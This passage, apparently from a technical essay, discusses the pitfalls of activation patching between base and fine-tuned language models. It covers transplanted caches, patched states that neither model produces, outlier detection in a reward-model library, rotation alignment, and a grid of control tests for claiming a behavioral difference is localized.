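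Loos and Eberle varied which model supplied the stored attention data for the answer. Swapping the prompt cache left record extraction and command parsing mostly intact, but both degraded much more when the base model also processed the answer tokens. A claim that a behavior "is in the prompt" should therefore specify which model processed the answer.

In Zhou's experiments, the choice of text made little difference. The interaction in the five pairs was 1.51 logits on text written by the instruction-tuned models and 1.49 on text from the base models. The late layers recomputed their own keys and values from the transplanted state at every position, so the hybrids never combined one model's late layers with the other model's stored keys and values for those layers. Cache patching creates that combination on purpose.

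### States that neither model would produce

A patch can put a network into a state that never occurs in either model. Suppose two activations are both always 0 in the base model and both always 1 in the fine-tuned model. A later neuron computes the first minus the second, with negative values set to zero, so it always outputs 0 in both models. Copying only the first activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model changes the pair to 1 and 0, and the later neuron then outputs 1. If that output happens to raise the behavior score, the patch seems to recover part of the gap between the models.

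This is a small version of a dormant pathway, a route through the network that normally carries no signal but can be activated by a patch. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that patching a direction can succeed through such a route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute how common this is in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations outside the model's normal range. Many of these may be harmless, because an unusual value has no effect if no later component reads it.

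Patches that change activations less are probably safer, because *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a result that interaction effects in patching grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. But patching a few components can produce a less natural state than patching many. In the example above, copying both activations produces a state that occurs in the fine-tuned model, while copying only one does not. The start of a recovery curve, where few components are patched and a difference may be labeled "local", may therefore be especially unreliable.

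*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, tries to detect the problem automatically. It records each component's normal activations and flags patched activations that lie too far from them. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of numbers is given how they normally vary together. The default cutoff is 2, but for a head that outputs 128 numbers, even normal activations would typically lie at a distance of about √128, or 11, if they follow the bell-shaped distribution the method assumes. A cutoff based on the distances of unpatched activations on new prompts would be more useful.

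The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores, and harmless otherwise. This threshold can't separate a real effect from a false one, because a patch that carries the behavior would also have a large effect. A researcher comparing two models also has to expect activations that are unusual for the base model, since training may have changed them. Activations that are unusual for both models are a better warning sign.

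### Do the two models use the same coordinates?

If fine-tuning has rotated the directions in the residual stream, the descendant's late layers will misread the base model's state, and the interaction will reflect a mismatch in coordinates instead of missing information. Zhou tested this with orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection R that brings one model's activations closest to the other's:

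minimize ‖A × R − B‖², where R may rotate or reflect but not stretch

A and B hold the two models' activations on the same prompts, after subtracting each model's average. For each of the five pairs, Zhou fitted R on half of the prompts and measured the interaction on the other half. The interaction was +1.609 logits without the alignment and +1.615 with it. Testing on separate prompts matters because a rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of parameters and could fit quirks of the prompts used to fit it.

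This is good evidence that one overall rotation doesn't explain the interaction. It doesn't rule out stretching, a curved distortion, or a rotation that differs between kinds of prompts. The fit also depends mostly on high-variance directions, so it could miss a mismatch in a low-variance direction that the late layers rely on.

The check also does not show that the hybrid's states are natural. In the example with two equal activations, the coordinates match perfectly, but neither model produces the patched state. Zhou also patched each model's own state back into that model, and this reproduced the model's output exactly. This confirms that the patching code works, but not that a mixture of two models behaves like either of them.

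### Tests to run before calling a difference local

Zhou's four combinations work for any chosen set of components, with the set and the rest of the network in place of the late and early layers. Two of the four are the unmodified models, which fix 0% and 100%. The other two are the installation and removal tests, and two controls check whether any disturbance of similar size would do the same. The grid gives the recovery fraction to expect for each hybrid under three explanations:

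| Hybrid | The difference is local | Other parts duplicate it | It also needs other parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen parts copied into the base model | near 100% | near 100% | low |
| Chosen parts reset to base values in the changed model | near 0% | near 100% | near 0% |
| Random parts, matched by number and layer, copied into the base model | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Base model's own activations from other prompts put into its chosen parts | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

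The grid is worth filling in separately for each kind of prompt, and with both weights and activations where possible. Self-repair would put the second row between its extremes, and Gong and colleagues' ranking can then help find the parts that compensate.

The 17-head study gives a result only for the first row, where the bad model is the recipient. Its reverse test injected a single direction instead of moving the heads, so it doesn't fill in the second row. Without that result, we can't tell whether those heads are the only place where the two models differ in this behavior or one of several.
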